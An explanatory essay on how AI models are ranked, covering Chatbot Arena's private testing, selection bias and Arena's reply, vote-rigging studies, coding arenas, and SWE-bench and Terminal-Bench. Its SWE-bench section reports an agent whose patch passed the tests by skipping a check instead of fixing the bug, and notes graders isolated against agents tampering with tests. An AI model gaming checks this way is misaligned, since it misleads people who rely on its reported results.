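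On the main board, the script found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. OpenAI and Nvidia had two each, and xAI, Reka, Alibaba and StepFun had one each. Cohere had four, which it had entered for the study's experiments. Meta had another 16 on Arena's board for models that read images. The researchers found no private models from academic labs, and they could not identify the owners of 14 others.

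These counts rely on the models' answers about their own identity. One model, "kronus", named Llama or Meta 73 times, but a few others were identified from a single answer. Other companies also build on Llama (Nvidia's two entries gave their name as "Llama Nemotron"), so some of the 27 might not have been Meta's. Meta was also preparing Llama 4 during this period, so its total may be unusually high. Arena's published reply to the study did not dispute the figure of 27.

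The researchers suspected that the practice was older, though the evidence is only circumstantial. In November 2024 a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a new Google model retook first place on the 21st. A company is unlikely to develop a new leading model in a week, but it could have been testing several versions.

### Unequal exposure and unequal data

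Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others'. On their busiest days in the sample, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of battles. The highest daily figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

Comparing the busiest days exaggerates the difference. The OpenAI figure comes from 34 of 100 battles on 28 February 2025, the day after the date in the model's name, GPT-4.5-preview-2025-02-27. A company with many models also has more chances to record an unusually high figure, which is the same statistical effect the study criticises in Arena's scores.

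Each battle sends the visitor's prompt to two models, and developers that run their own models can keep the prompts their models receive. The study estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. It estimated that the 83 open-weight models, which people can download under various restrictions, received 29.7% in total, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. A developer whose model ran on another company's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data from that model's battles.

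Testing more private versions also gives a company more data. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena stops collecting data on old models when it retires them. It officially listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing in battles, including 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones. In a simulation with four hypothetical models, removing one halfway through, while the mix of tasks was changing, altered the final rank of all four.

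Access to the data is valuable partly because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training examples. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

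| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, which is worth about 200 rating points against the same opponent. General knowledge did not improve. The researchers call this overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of a test instead of a skill that carries over to other work. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because a model trained on visitors' questions may really have become better at answering them. But it does show that a model can improve greatly on Arena-style prompts without improving elsewhere.

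### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model, all with a true rating of 1400. Each copy meets different visitors, prompts and opponents, so the scores will differ by chance. For a model with $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents, the study gives the standard deviation of this noise as

$$\sigma_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

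which is 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. Ten scores with that much noise would typically come out near 1390, 1394, 1396, 1398, 1399, 1401, 1402, 1404, 1406 and 1410. Their average is 1400, but the developer publishes the copy with 1410. Every vote is honest. The score is ten points too high because the developer picked it for being the highest.

A single score has about a 10% chance of being more than eight points too high. With ten scores, the chance that at least one is that lucky is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. In general, if $F(x)$ is the chance that one score falls below $x$, the chance that all $N$ of them do is $F(x)^N$. The best score therefore exceeds the true rating $\mu$ on average by

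$$E[\max] - \mu = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - F(x)^N\big)\,dx$$

This is positive whenever there are at least two entries and some noise, because $F(x)^N$ is smaller than $F(x)$ wherever $F(x)$ lies between 0 and 1.

In practice, a developer tests versions that differ from each other. Say their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. The version with the highest score is then probably better than the average version as well as luckier. If both the true ratings and the noise follow a normal distribution, the two parts can be calculated separately. The table shows the average result in rating points, with 3,000 votes for each version:

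| Versions tested | Identical versions: luck | Different versions: real advantage | Different versions: luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

With ten different versions, the published score is about 32 points above the average version's true rating. Of those points, 29 reflect visitors' real preference for the published version over the average one. More votes would remove only the other three.

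Much of the dispute is over how to interpret that 29-point gain. The study treats all of it as bias, because a competitor that enters only once gets the score of a typical version. In its simulation of two companies, the one with weaker models on average came out ahead by testing several and publishing the best. Arena's view is that the developer has used the benchmark as intended, to find a better model.

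For someone who wants to use the published model, Arena's view is more useful, but only if the developer releases the version that won and the user shares the preferences of Arena's voters. Meta did not release the winning version of Maverick. Choosing the version with the most votes also does not select for skill at changing code in a repository or operating tools.

### The simulated gain and the live test

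The study's best-known estimate is that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points. It comes from a simulation that drew true ratings from a normal distribution around 1200. A 100-point gain from ten draws requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, more than three times the value in the example above. The revised paper of May 2025 also reports a gain of 50 points from 20 versions, which implies a standard deviation of about 27, but its summary of findings still gives the larger estimate. Only the developers know how much their private versions really differ, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but 100 points looks high.

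The researchers also ran a live test. In March 2025 they entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, without telling Arena that the two were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The researchers then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

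Arena later gave margins of ±27 for one of the identical copies and roughly ±20 for the other. With margins that wide, chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a third of the time. The result confirms that identical copies can land several places apart, but it isn't evidence of a flaw in the ratings beyond ordinary noise. The 38-point gap between the larger models would be about two standard errors if their margins were similar, so it probably reflects some real difference. Both gaps are well below 100 points, though each test involved only two entries.

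### Arena's reply

Arena, then called LMArena, answered in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Several of its objections concern facts.

The disagreement over the share of open models is the easiest to settle. LMArena objected to the study's figure of 8.8% and said the correct one was 40.9%. The lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. In the revised study, open-weight and open-source models together have 38.6% of the data, which is close to LMArena's figure.

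LMArena pointed out that the 100-point gain from private testing depended on a spread between versions that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For 50 identical versions, the study's appendix gives 17.7 points, using an approximation that overestimates the gain, and the exact calculation gives 14.3. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how much of the gain comes from luck. The 100 points also include real differences between versions, which LMArena does not count as bias.

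LMArena added that the effect of luck disappears as new votes arrive. The arithmetic supports this, but it takes many votes. If a score based on 3,000 test votes is ten points too high, another 27,000 votes would reduce the error to one point. Until then, the developer can advertise the higher score, including during launch week, when a high score helps most.

LMArena replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error and that it had given the researchers those margins, which the paper omitted. This objection is fair, because the difference in rank between the copies means little without the margins.

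LMArena also rejected the 112% gain as evidence about Arena, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. The researchers had relied on a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings. Their experiment makes it plausible that training on Arena data would also win a model more human votes, but it did not test this, and a correlation across many models does not guarantee it.

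The dispute over whether Arena had an "unstated policy" is partly about wording. LMArena said it had published its rules for testing unreleased models on 1 March 2024, but in the same reply it promised to update them to "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple versions. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* contains such a sentence, and also offers developers a sample of up to 20% of the votes. So private testing was public knowledge, but a developer who read the rules in 2024 might not have realised that it could enter many versions at once.

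Other disagreements concern policy. LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could submit as many models as Arena had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But at least four of Cohere's models were part of the study, and letting every developer submit models still favours companies that can afford to build dozens of versions. LMArena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often, regardless of developer, to give visitors a better experience. The study recommended that Arena instead choose pairs of models to reduce uncertainty in the ratings.

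The deepest disagreement was over unpublished scores. The study recommended that Arena permanently publish every result, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to three private versions at a time. It argued that there was no scientific justification for letting developers choose which scores to disclose. LMArena said it had always published results only for publicly available models. Arena also argues that companies test many variations internally anyway, and that testing them on its site lets ordinary users influence which ones are released. That is a reasonable argument for private testing, but it doesn't explain why the number of versions should stay secret.

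Some news coverage went further than the study. Live Science ran the headline *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*. The study suggested that some of the problems might have built up gradually, through design choices and concessions to large companies, and it acknowledged how much work the organisers had put into the site.

### The rules since 2025

In its reply, LMArena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The rule Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 is broader and covers any model that a developer tests anonymously and then releases. Arena labels the score "preliminary" until the model has enough votes from after the release, but has not published a fixed number. If the earlier votes stay in the calculation, adding 2,000 new votes to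 3,000 old ones would reduce the effect of luck in the old votes by 40%.

In July 2025 Arena also tightened its limits on repeated prompts. It now keeps only a sample of the votes on the most common prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. This reduces the advantage of a developer who has prepared for popular questions.

Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026 has a rule that fits the Maverick case. A developer can get a score before its model is available elsewhere, but it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and it must release the model within two weeks. If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the right one. The April version also let developers of public models choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can change a model's style, but the current version no longer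 mentions this.

Under the current policy, Arena will not stop testing a public model once it has begun, and it publishes the score whatever the result. Developers may still test several versions of an unreleased model, see the results privately and withdraw any version they like, and Arena gives them conversation data to help improve their models. The policy does not limit the number of versions or require that number to be disclosed. The "preliminary" label means that a score may change, but it is the same however many versions were tested.

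### Dishonest votes and decisive votes

Private testing can raise a score even if every voter is honest, but dishonest voters could also distort the rankings. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study carried out with Arena's developers, found that an attacker could recognise a chosen model's anonymous answers with more than 95% accuracy. In a simulation based on past votes, it took about 700 dishonest votes to move the second-placed model to first, and about 3,100 to move the fifth-placed model there.

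The attacker would have to go through far more battles than that, because the chosen model appears in only a few of them. Moving from second to first required about 45,000 battles, and moving from fifth to first about 206,000. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe a method that needs fewer votes. Arena fits all its ratings together, so a vote between two other models can also help the chosen one. In simulations that started from about 1.7 million real votes, they improved models' ranks with hundreds of new votes. In one demonstration they moved a small Microsoft model up 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it up by one.

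Both teams worked offline and warned Arena in 2024. Arena already had bot protection, rate limits on voting and checks for malicious users, and it was adding a login and more bot tests. At the time it knew of no real attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The simulations show how much damage rigged votes could do if they got through, but don't measure how many would.

A few honest votes can also decide which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, deleted them and recalculated all the ratings to check the result.

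| Data | Votes or games removed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena chat votes | 2 | 57,477 |
| Arena votes on web development | 18 | 10,501 |
| Arena votes on search answers | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 |

In the chat data, two versions of GPT-4 were almost level at the top. The one in second place had lost one battle each to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those two losses put it first. Upsets like these have the most influence because they are so improbable under the rating formula. When the researchers had a newer AI model review the two votes, it rated both as untypical of users' preferences.

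This is a worst case, since the researchers searched for the two most damaging votes out of 57,477. Removing two at random would be very unlikely to change the leader. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, as their overlapping margins would also suggest. Rankings in professional basketball are sensitive in the same way, so the problem is not limited to anonymous voters. However, Huang and colleagues also found cases in which Arena's method of ranking by margins produced a single leader, but removing a small fraction of votes meant that model no longer held first place alone.

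MT-bench was much more stable, which the researchers suggest is due to its expert judges and carefully written questions. It also compared only six models, which makes near-ties at the top less likely.

### Who pays for the leaderboard

Arena started selling evaluations in September 2025, and by December its sales were running at about $30 million a year. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and another funding round followed in October.

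Arena's customers include the companies it ranks. In *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, Sacra, an investment research firm, describes how AI labs pay Arena to test models privately before release and then compete on its public leaderboard. By Sacra's count, Arena has run more than 300 such tests. Sacra sees a risk to public trust even if the payments never affect a ranking, because buyers have to believe that nobody can pay for a ranking.

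The main argument in Arena's favour is that it doesn't choose the winners. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* notes that paid tests use the same anonymous voting system as public ones. Arena has also published some of the data and the code that turns votes into ratings, so outsiders can check part of the work. Arena's main asset is a trusted leaderboard, so it would lose a great deal if customers caught it selling places.

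These safeguards protect the vote count better than they protect the rules. Arena decides how many private versions a developer may test, which results stay hidden, how often each model appears and who receives the data. The study proposed restricting private testing, which Arena now sells as a service. Arena therefore has a conflict of interest, although there is no public evidence that a payment has ever changed a score.

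The study also proposed that developers disclose how many private versions they tested before each launch. Readers could then estimate how much of a new model's lead might come from choosing the best of many versions. The paid service could continue unchanged, and the scores of unreleased models would stay private.

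## Arena votes on code

Arena's coding category is part of the Text Arena and consists of ordinary chat battles about code. Meta's experimental Maverick tied for first in this category. An answer is usually a block of code with some explanation, and Arena doesn't run the code. A careful voter can copy both programs into an editor and try them, but on the page voters can only check whether the code looks right.

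Reading code without running it is a weak check. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies going back to 1990 in which people often misjudged code they hadn't run. In its own example, two models were asked for a gallery website. The code from both looked reasonable, but only one program produced a working, attractive grid of images.

Arena and outside researchers have therefore tried collecting votes in other settings: inside a code editor, on programs that the voter can run, and on whole web applications built by agents.

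### Code in a chat answer

Many prompts in the coding category have little to do with changing a program. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Copilot Arena* that only 40% of them contained any code, and only 2.6% asked the model to fill a gap in existing code. Others asked for an explanation or for a command to type. In October 2025 Arena tightened the filter to remove prompts that merely resembled code, such as text in markdown formatting, and applied the change to old votes too. A month later it added categories by occupation, including one for software and IT services.

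On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's software category with 1549 points, one more than Gemini 4 Argon. Meta's Muse Wonder was third. Anthropic's best entry, Claude Opus 4.7, was fifth, and OpenAI's best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was eleventh. Only 22 points separated the leader from GPT-6 Astra in fifteenth place, so voters comparing those two would choose each about half the time. The votes can't show whether these models answer software questions about equally well or differ in ways that aren't visible to someone reading the code.

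### Suggestions inside an editor

Copilot Arena was a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Like GitHub Copilot, it suggested code while a programmer typed, but it showed two suggestions from different models, one above the other. The programmer pressed Tab to accept the upper one or Shift+Tab to accept the lower one, and the extension counted this as a vote. Anyone who liked neither could keep typing. The extension put the models in random order, and it waited for both suggestions before showing either so that the faster model had no advantage.

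Programmers were less likely to accept any suggestion after a long wait, so Chi and colleagues selected faster pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. They also had to adapt the chat models, most of which write from beginning to end and did badly at filling a gap between existing lines. They had the models repeat a little of the code on either side of the gap, then deleted the overlap. On a separate test, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 56.1% to 73.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. Most of the earlier failures had been formatting errors and duplicated code rather than faulty logic.

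In three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The extension had served over 4.5 million suggestions, about 390 for every vote. The median voter took seven seconds to choose.

Seven seconds is a short time to decide, but these voters were already working on the surrounding code, so they could judge whether a suggestion fitted the file's names, structure and purpose. A chat voter usually can't. They couldn't run the suggestion before accepting it, and deleting the code a minute later didn't change their vote. Chi and colleagues propose measuring how long accepted code is kept, which would help detect such deletions.

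DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on top, with Mistral's Codestral close behind. The researchers compared their ranking with others using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and near 0 if they are unrelated:

| Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Arena's coding category | 0.62 |
| Text Arena overall | 0.48 |
| Three benchmarks with fixed coding problems | −0.15 to 0.10 |

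Chi and colleagues think human feedback captures qualities that the fixed problems miss. That is plausible, but each comparison involved at most ten models. With so few, even a correlation of 0.62 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a true correlation of 0.5 could appear as roughly 0.1 by chance. The table is therefore better evidence that the rankings differ than of how much.

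A second analysis gives a likely reason for the difference. The researchers split the votes by type of task and counted how many of the 90 win rates between models changed by more than 16.6 percentage points. Twenty-eight changed that much between algorithm problems and frontend or backend work, compared with only six between Python and all other programming languages. Algorithm problems made up just 18% of the work in Copilot Arena, but many coding benchmarks consist mainly of them. Small models in particular did better on the benchmarks than with programmers, perhaps because they were trained on too many algorithm problems.

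Preference votes can also give credit for partial success. A suggestion with one wrong variable name fails a test, but a programmer may accept it and correct the name.

### Programs the voter can run

BigCodeArena added code execution to Arena's two-answer format. The site extracted the program from each answer, installed the libraries it needed, ran it in an isolated environment and displayed both results together. Voters could click through a web page, play a game, read error messages or edit the code and run it again. Besides the overall vote, they could judge the answers on correctness, efficiency, maintainability and design.

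The site opened in February 2025 with ten models, and in five months it collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses. The organisers also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience. After removing conversations that had fewer than two turns or in which no program was run, they had 4,731 votes. About 36% of all prompts were for web design, 23% for algorithmic problems and 16% for games.

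Zhuo and colleagues conclude that running programs makes votes more reliable, but they didn't have people vote once before running the programs and again afterwards. They measured the effect on AI judges instead. Fifteen models tried to predict the human votes, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it, such as text output and screenshots. They could choose either answer or a tie. The table shows how often four of them matched the voters:

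| AI judge | Code only | Code and results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the fifteen models improved. The two that got worse were both InternVL models, which apparently handled the extra images badly. The other thirteen gained an average of about 14 percentage points on diagrams, 7 on algorithmic problems, 5 on games and only 3 on web design.

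The human voters had already seen the programs run, so the experiment shows that their votes reflected something the AI judges couldn't get from the code. It doesn't show that the votes reflected correctness, because a screenshot also reveals colours and layout, and the largest gain came on diagrams, where the output is itself a picture. The gain on web design may have been small because the judges saw only the opening screen, while voters could click the buttons.

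Voters usually tested programs only briefly. Of 5,557 recorded sessions with a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In an average session with a program built in React, a popular toolkit for web interfaces, the user clicked about six times and pressed twelve keys. That is enough to find a broken button, but probably not a bug that appears only with unusual input.

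Expert reviewers mostly agreed with the original votes. Two programmers with more than five years' experience ran the programs from 470 conversations and cast their own votes, with up to ten minutes for each. They agreed with the original voters in 80.4% and 86.0% of cases, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). However, they worked under the same conditions as the voters, so they could have missed the same hidden faults.

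OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini led the ranking, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ranking correlated at 0.68 with Arena's coding category but only 0.43 with BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems scored by tests. These voters could run the code, but their ranking was still closer to that of Arena's coding voters, who had mostly read it, than to the test results. This comparison is again based on few models, and BigCodeBench covers only one of the site's ten languages.

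### Web applications built by agents

Arena's site for running code began as WebDev Arena. A visitor described a web application, two anonymous models each wrote a version, and both versions ran side by side. Willison noted in *WebDev Arena* that the site really tested one particular set of tools: React, the programming language TypeScript and the styling library Tailwind. The site also showed applications that contained errors, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, so voters could penalise a model for a program that failed.

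On 12 November 2025, Arena replaced WebDev Arena with Code Arena, where models work as agents. They use tools to create, read and edit files and run commands, and they can revise their work over many steps. Arena started the new leaderboard from zero because the old votes came from a different environment. Code Arena is separate from the coding category in Text Arena.

The visitor watches the application being built, tries it in a live preview and can read the source code. Arena (2026) explains in its instructions that the voting buttons appear only after the visitor has opened both previews. Each voter has therefore at least looked at both applications, but may not have tested them. Arena asks voters to consider whether the application works, is easy to use and matches the request, as well as design and taste. Voters combine these criteria into a single choice, so an attractive application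 with a minor fault can beat a plain one that works perfectly.

On 26 February 2026, Arena split the leaderboard into two categories. The HTML category covers pages that fit in a single document. The React category covers applications with many files, where the model must keep the parts consistent, move users between pages and keep track of what they have done. Judging by the growth in votes that winter, single-document work accounted for roughly 70% of votes before the split.

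The split made the scores more specific but less certain. On Arena's HTML board of 24 February, the first-place model scored 1557±33 from only 419 votes, and the third-place model scored 1522±43 from 222.

Code Arena expanded to full-stack work on 2 July 2026. Its agents can set up databases and user accounts, connect to outside services, search the web and run any shell command. Arena says users can also put the finished application online. Users get these features by asking for a full-stack application or part of one, such as a login, and can inspect the database before voting. Arena added a separate full-stack leaderboard on 28 July.

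Code Arena runs models in its own harness, but it also lists some models running in their developer's harness. In March 2026 Arena added three OpenAI entries labelled "codex-harness", after OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It added GPT-5.5 with the same label in May and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, then added GPT-5.6 Sol without the label at the end of July. Voters judge the model and OpenAI's software together in the labelled entries, so those scores don't measure the model alone.

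### The WebDev rankings of 2026

The WebDev board changes quickly. In mid-January, LMArena's *Code Arena* (2026) had one Anthropic model clearly in first place, with 1510±10. Four weeks later, on 12 February, that model was evidently the one in third place. By then Arena had 151,146 votes on 41 models, and these were the top eight:

| Rank | Company | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
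| 1 | Anthropic | 1567 ± 17 | 1,625 | 1–2 |
| 2 | Anthropic | 1560 ± 15 | 2,113 | 1–2 |
| 3 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 8 | 9,892 | 3 |
| 4 | OpenAI | 1473 ± 16 | 1,691 | 4–7 |
| 5 | Anthropic | 1469 ± 8 | 10,054 | 4–6 |
| 6 | Z.ai | 1449 ± 16 | 1,643 | 4–11 |
| 7 | Google | 1449 ± 8 | 16,009 | 6–10 |
| 8 | Moonshot | 1447 ± 12 | 2,916 | 5–11 |

The two leaders were almost certainly the versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that Arena had added a few days earlier. Their ratings were too close to tell which was ahead, but both were clearly higher than the rest.

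The rating gaps between models are much larger than in the Text Arena's software category. The first and eighth models are 120 points apart, which corresponds to a 67% win rate for the first, while in the November software ranking fifteen models fall within 22 points. The two rankings are nine months apart and list different models, so stronger competition in November may explain part of the difference. Larger gaps would also be expected if voters can see faults more easily in a running application than in a page of code.

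On 5 June, Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking led Arena's WebDev board with 1567. Claude Fable 5 joined five days later, and by 19 June it led the board's 90 models with 1654. The board had 391,241 votes in total. The highest-rated cheaper model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 1593. Arena gave no margins of error in this price comparison. If they were similar to those of the newcomers in February, about 15 to 17 points, the 61-point lead was well beyond chance.

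On 12 July, Arena recalculated Fable 5's score using only votes from 1 July onwards. It has since added Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to the leaderboard, so the June ranking is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### What a working preview leaves out

Suppose two agents each build an online shop with customer accounts. One sets up the database so that customers can see only their own orders. The other doesn't, so anyone with some technical knowledge can read everyone's orders. A voter who signs up, buys one item and logs out sees no difference between the shops. The voter would need to open a second account and try to read the first account's orders, or read and understand the database rules. Code Arena makes both possible, but few people are likely to do either before voting.

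Visitors can judge some of a program's maintainability by continuing the conversation and asking for changes. Zhuo and colleagues noticed that most users of BigCodeArena asked for extra features in later turns. If the first version was badly organised, the second may break in the preview. But conversations there averaged only about two turns, while the problems caused by badly organised code usually appear after months of changes by different people.

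Arena votes on code reflect little about how well a model's code fits with existing code. BigCodeArena instructed models to put the whole program in one file. Code Arena allows multiple files, but visitors typically ask for something new, so the model has no older code to break or colleagues' conventions to follow. Copilot Arena did involve existing code, but users voted only on short suggestions that nobody had run.

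Code Arena's prompts also cover a narrow range of work. In May 2026 Arena sorted more than 250,000 of them into seven overlapping categories, all within web development. The largest, with about 29% of prompts, was for sites and applications modelled on an existing design, such as a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows. The others included marketing sites, dashboards, games and simulations. The order of the models changed with the category. GPT-5.5 was especially strong in games and simulations, and Meta's Muse Spark in marketing sites and consumer products. Since the order changes even within web development, it can't be expected to hold for a payment system or a compiler.

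Code Arena is most useful to someone who, like its visitors, wants a new web application that looks good and works when tried. For that purpose, its votes are better evidence than votes on code in a chat. They are much weaker evidence of how well a model fixes a bug in a large, old program, where a successful fix may change nothing that a visitor can see.

Votes could better reflect coding work if voters had to keep working with the response they chose. Devin, a commercial coding agent, let users compare two responses during their normal work and continued from the one they chose. On Devin's *Arena Leaderboard*, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had 1015±30 points, ahead of OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.3-Codex with 959±27. Users may have valued a quick reply as well as good code. Some margins of error were also as wide as ±65.

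## SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench: coding scored by tests

Software tests can detect bug fixes that Arena's voters would miss. A test is a short program that runs part of another program and checks the result. Unlike votes, which measure which result people prefer, tests measure whether the code works, at least in the cases they cover.

The best-known coding benchmarks scored by tests are SWE-bench, which uses bug reports from real Python projects, and Terminal-Bench, which gives agents command-line tasks. Both report a pass rate, the share of tasks an agent completes.

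### One SWE-bench task

In a shared software project, people report bugs as issues and submit fixes as pull requests, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these records into tasks. It started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. It also required at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks.

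The task sympy-22714 comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that creating a point with coordinates 1 and 2 crashed the program when automatic evaluation was off. The error message was "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate was imaginary.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. An average SWE-bench repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests, and the agent has to find the lines to change itself. It would typically search the code for the error message, run the user's example to reproduce the crash, edit a file and run the example again. When the agent stops, the harness saves the changes as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.

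The grading program applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check whether the agent fixed the bug. Others pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the agent broke anything. The agent gets full credit if every test passes, even if the patch is clumsy, and no credit otherwise.

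SymPy's developers fixed the bug by correcting the check so that it rejected only imaginary coordinates. An agent called CodeStory instead made the program skip the check whenever automatic evaluation was off. That stopped the crash, and the patch passed the tests. But in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used their own test to show that SymPy would now accept an imaginary coordinate in that mode. A person who tried only the example in the issue would have missed the fault too.

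### One Terminal-Bench task

People write Terminal-Bench tasks by hand. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of each task: a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. The container is an isolated computing environment with the files and programs the task needs, and the reference solution shows one valid way to complete it.

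Suppose the task is to repair a damaged database. The agent works on the command line until it stops or runs out of time, and then tests check the database. The score doesn't depend on which commands the agent used or how confident its final message sounds.

Since version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench software has copied the agent's finished files to a second container for grading, which makes it harder for the agent to tamper with the tests. The files can be programs, trained models, formal proofs, engineering drawings or musical scores.

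### From 2% to 80% on SWE-bench

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. The models didn't yet work as agents. A search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model had to write its patch from those. When limited to 27,000 tokens of files, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Even when Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%.

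Some tasks were also unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three people for each, and kept 500. It released these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*), and developers soon quoted scores on it in most announcements of new models. The set is a narrow sample of programming, since 231 of the 500 tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

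By February 2026 the leading models were hard to tell apart. The SWE-bench team ran them all in the same simple agent, and the top ten scored between 70.0% and 76.8% (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Claude Opus 4.5 came first, about a point ahead of its successor, Opus 4.6. With 500 tasks, a score in this range has a margin of error of almost four points, so the order of the first few models means little.

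### Why OpenAI stopped using Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow improvement.

At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In a task from the project pylint, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so an agent fails if it solves the problem but gives the function another name. In a SymPy task, the tests check all three bugs fixed in the original pull request, but the agent receives a description of only one.

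The 59.4% applies only to unusually difficult tasks. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, which is still more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. If no agent could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, and the top scores were already close to that.

The other reason was contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. The projects in SWE-bench and their fixes are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models for memorized details of each task. Gemini 3 Flash, given only one task's identifier, reproduced details of the task's description and the human fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact change made in a third.

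Contamination makes faulty tests more misleading, because a model that remembers the answer can pass a test that a model working only from the description would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter named "edit_only", which the description doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

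OpenAI's probes prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how much this raised any score. OpenAI competes with the companies whose models led the benchmark, but its examples are public, so others can check them against the original projects.

### SWE-bench Pro and SWE-rebench

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Some of the tasks would take a professional hours or days, and part of the set is private to limit contamination. At launch, every model tested scored below 45%.

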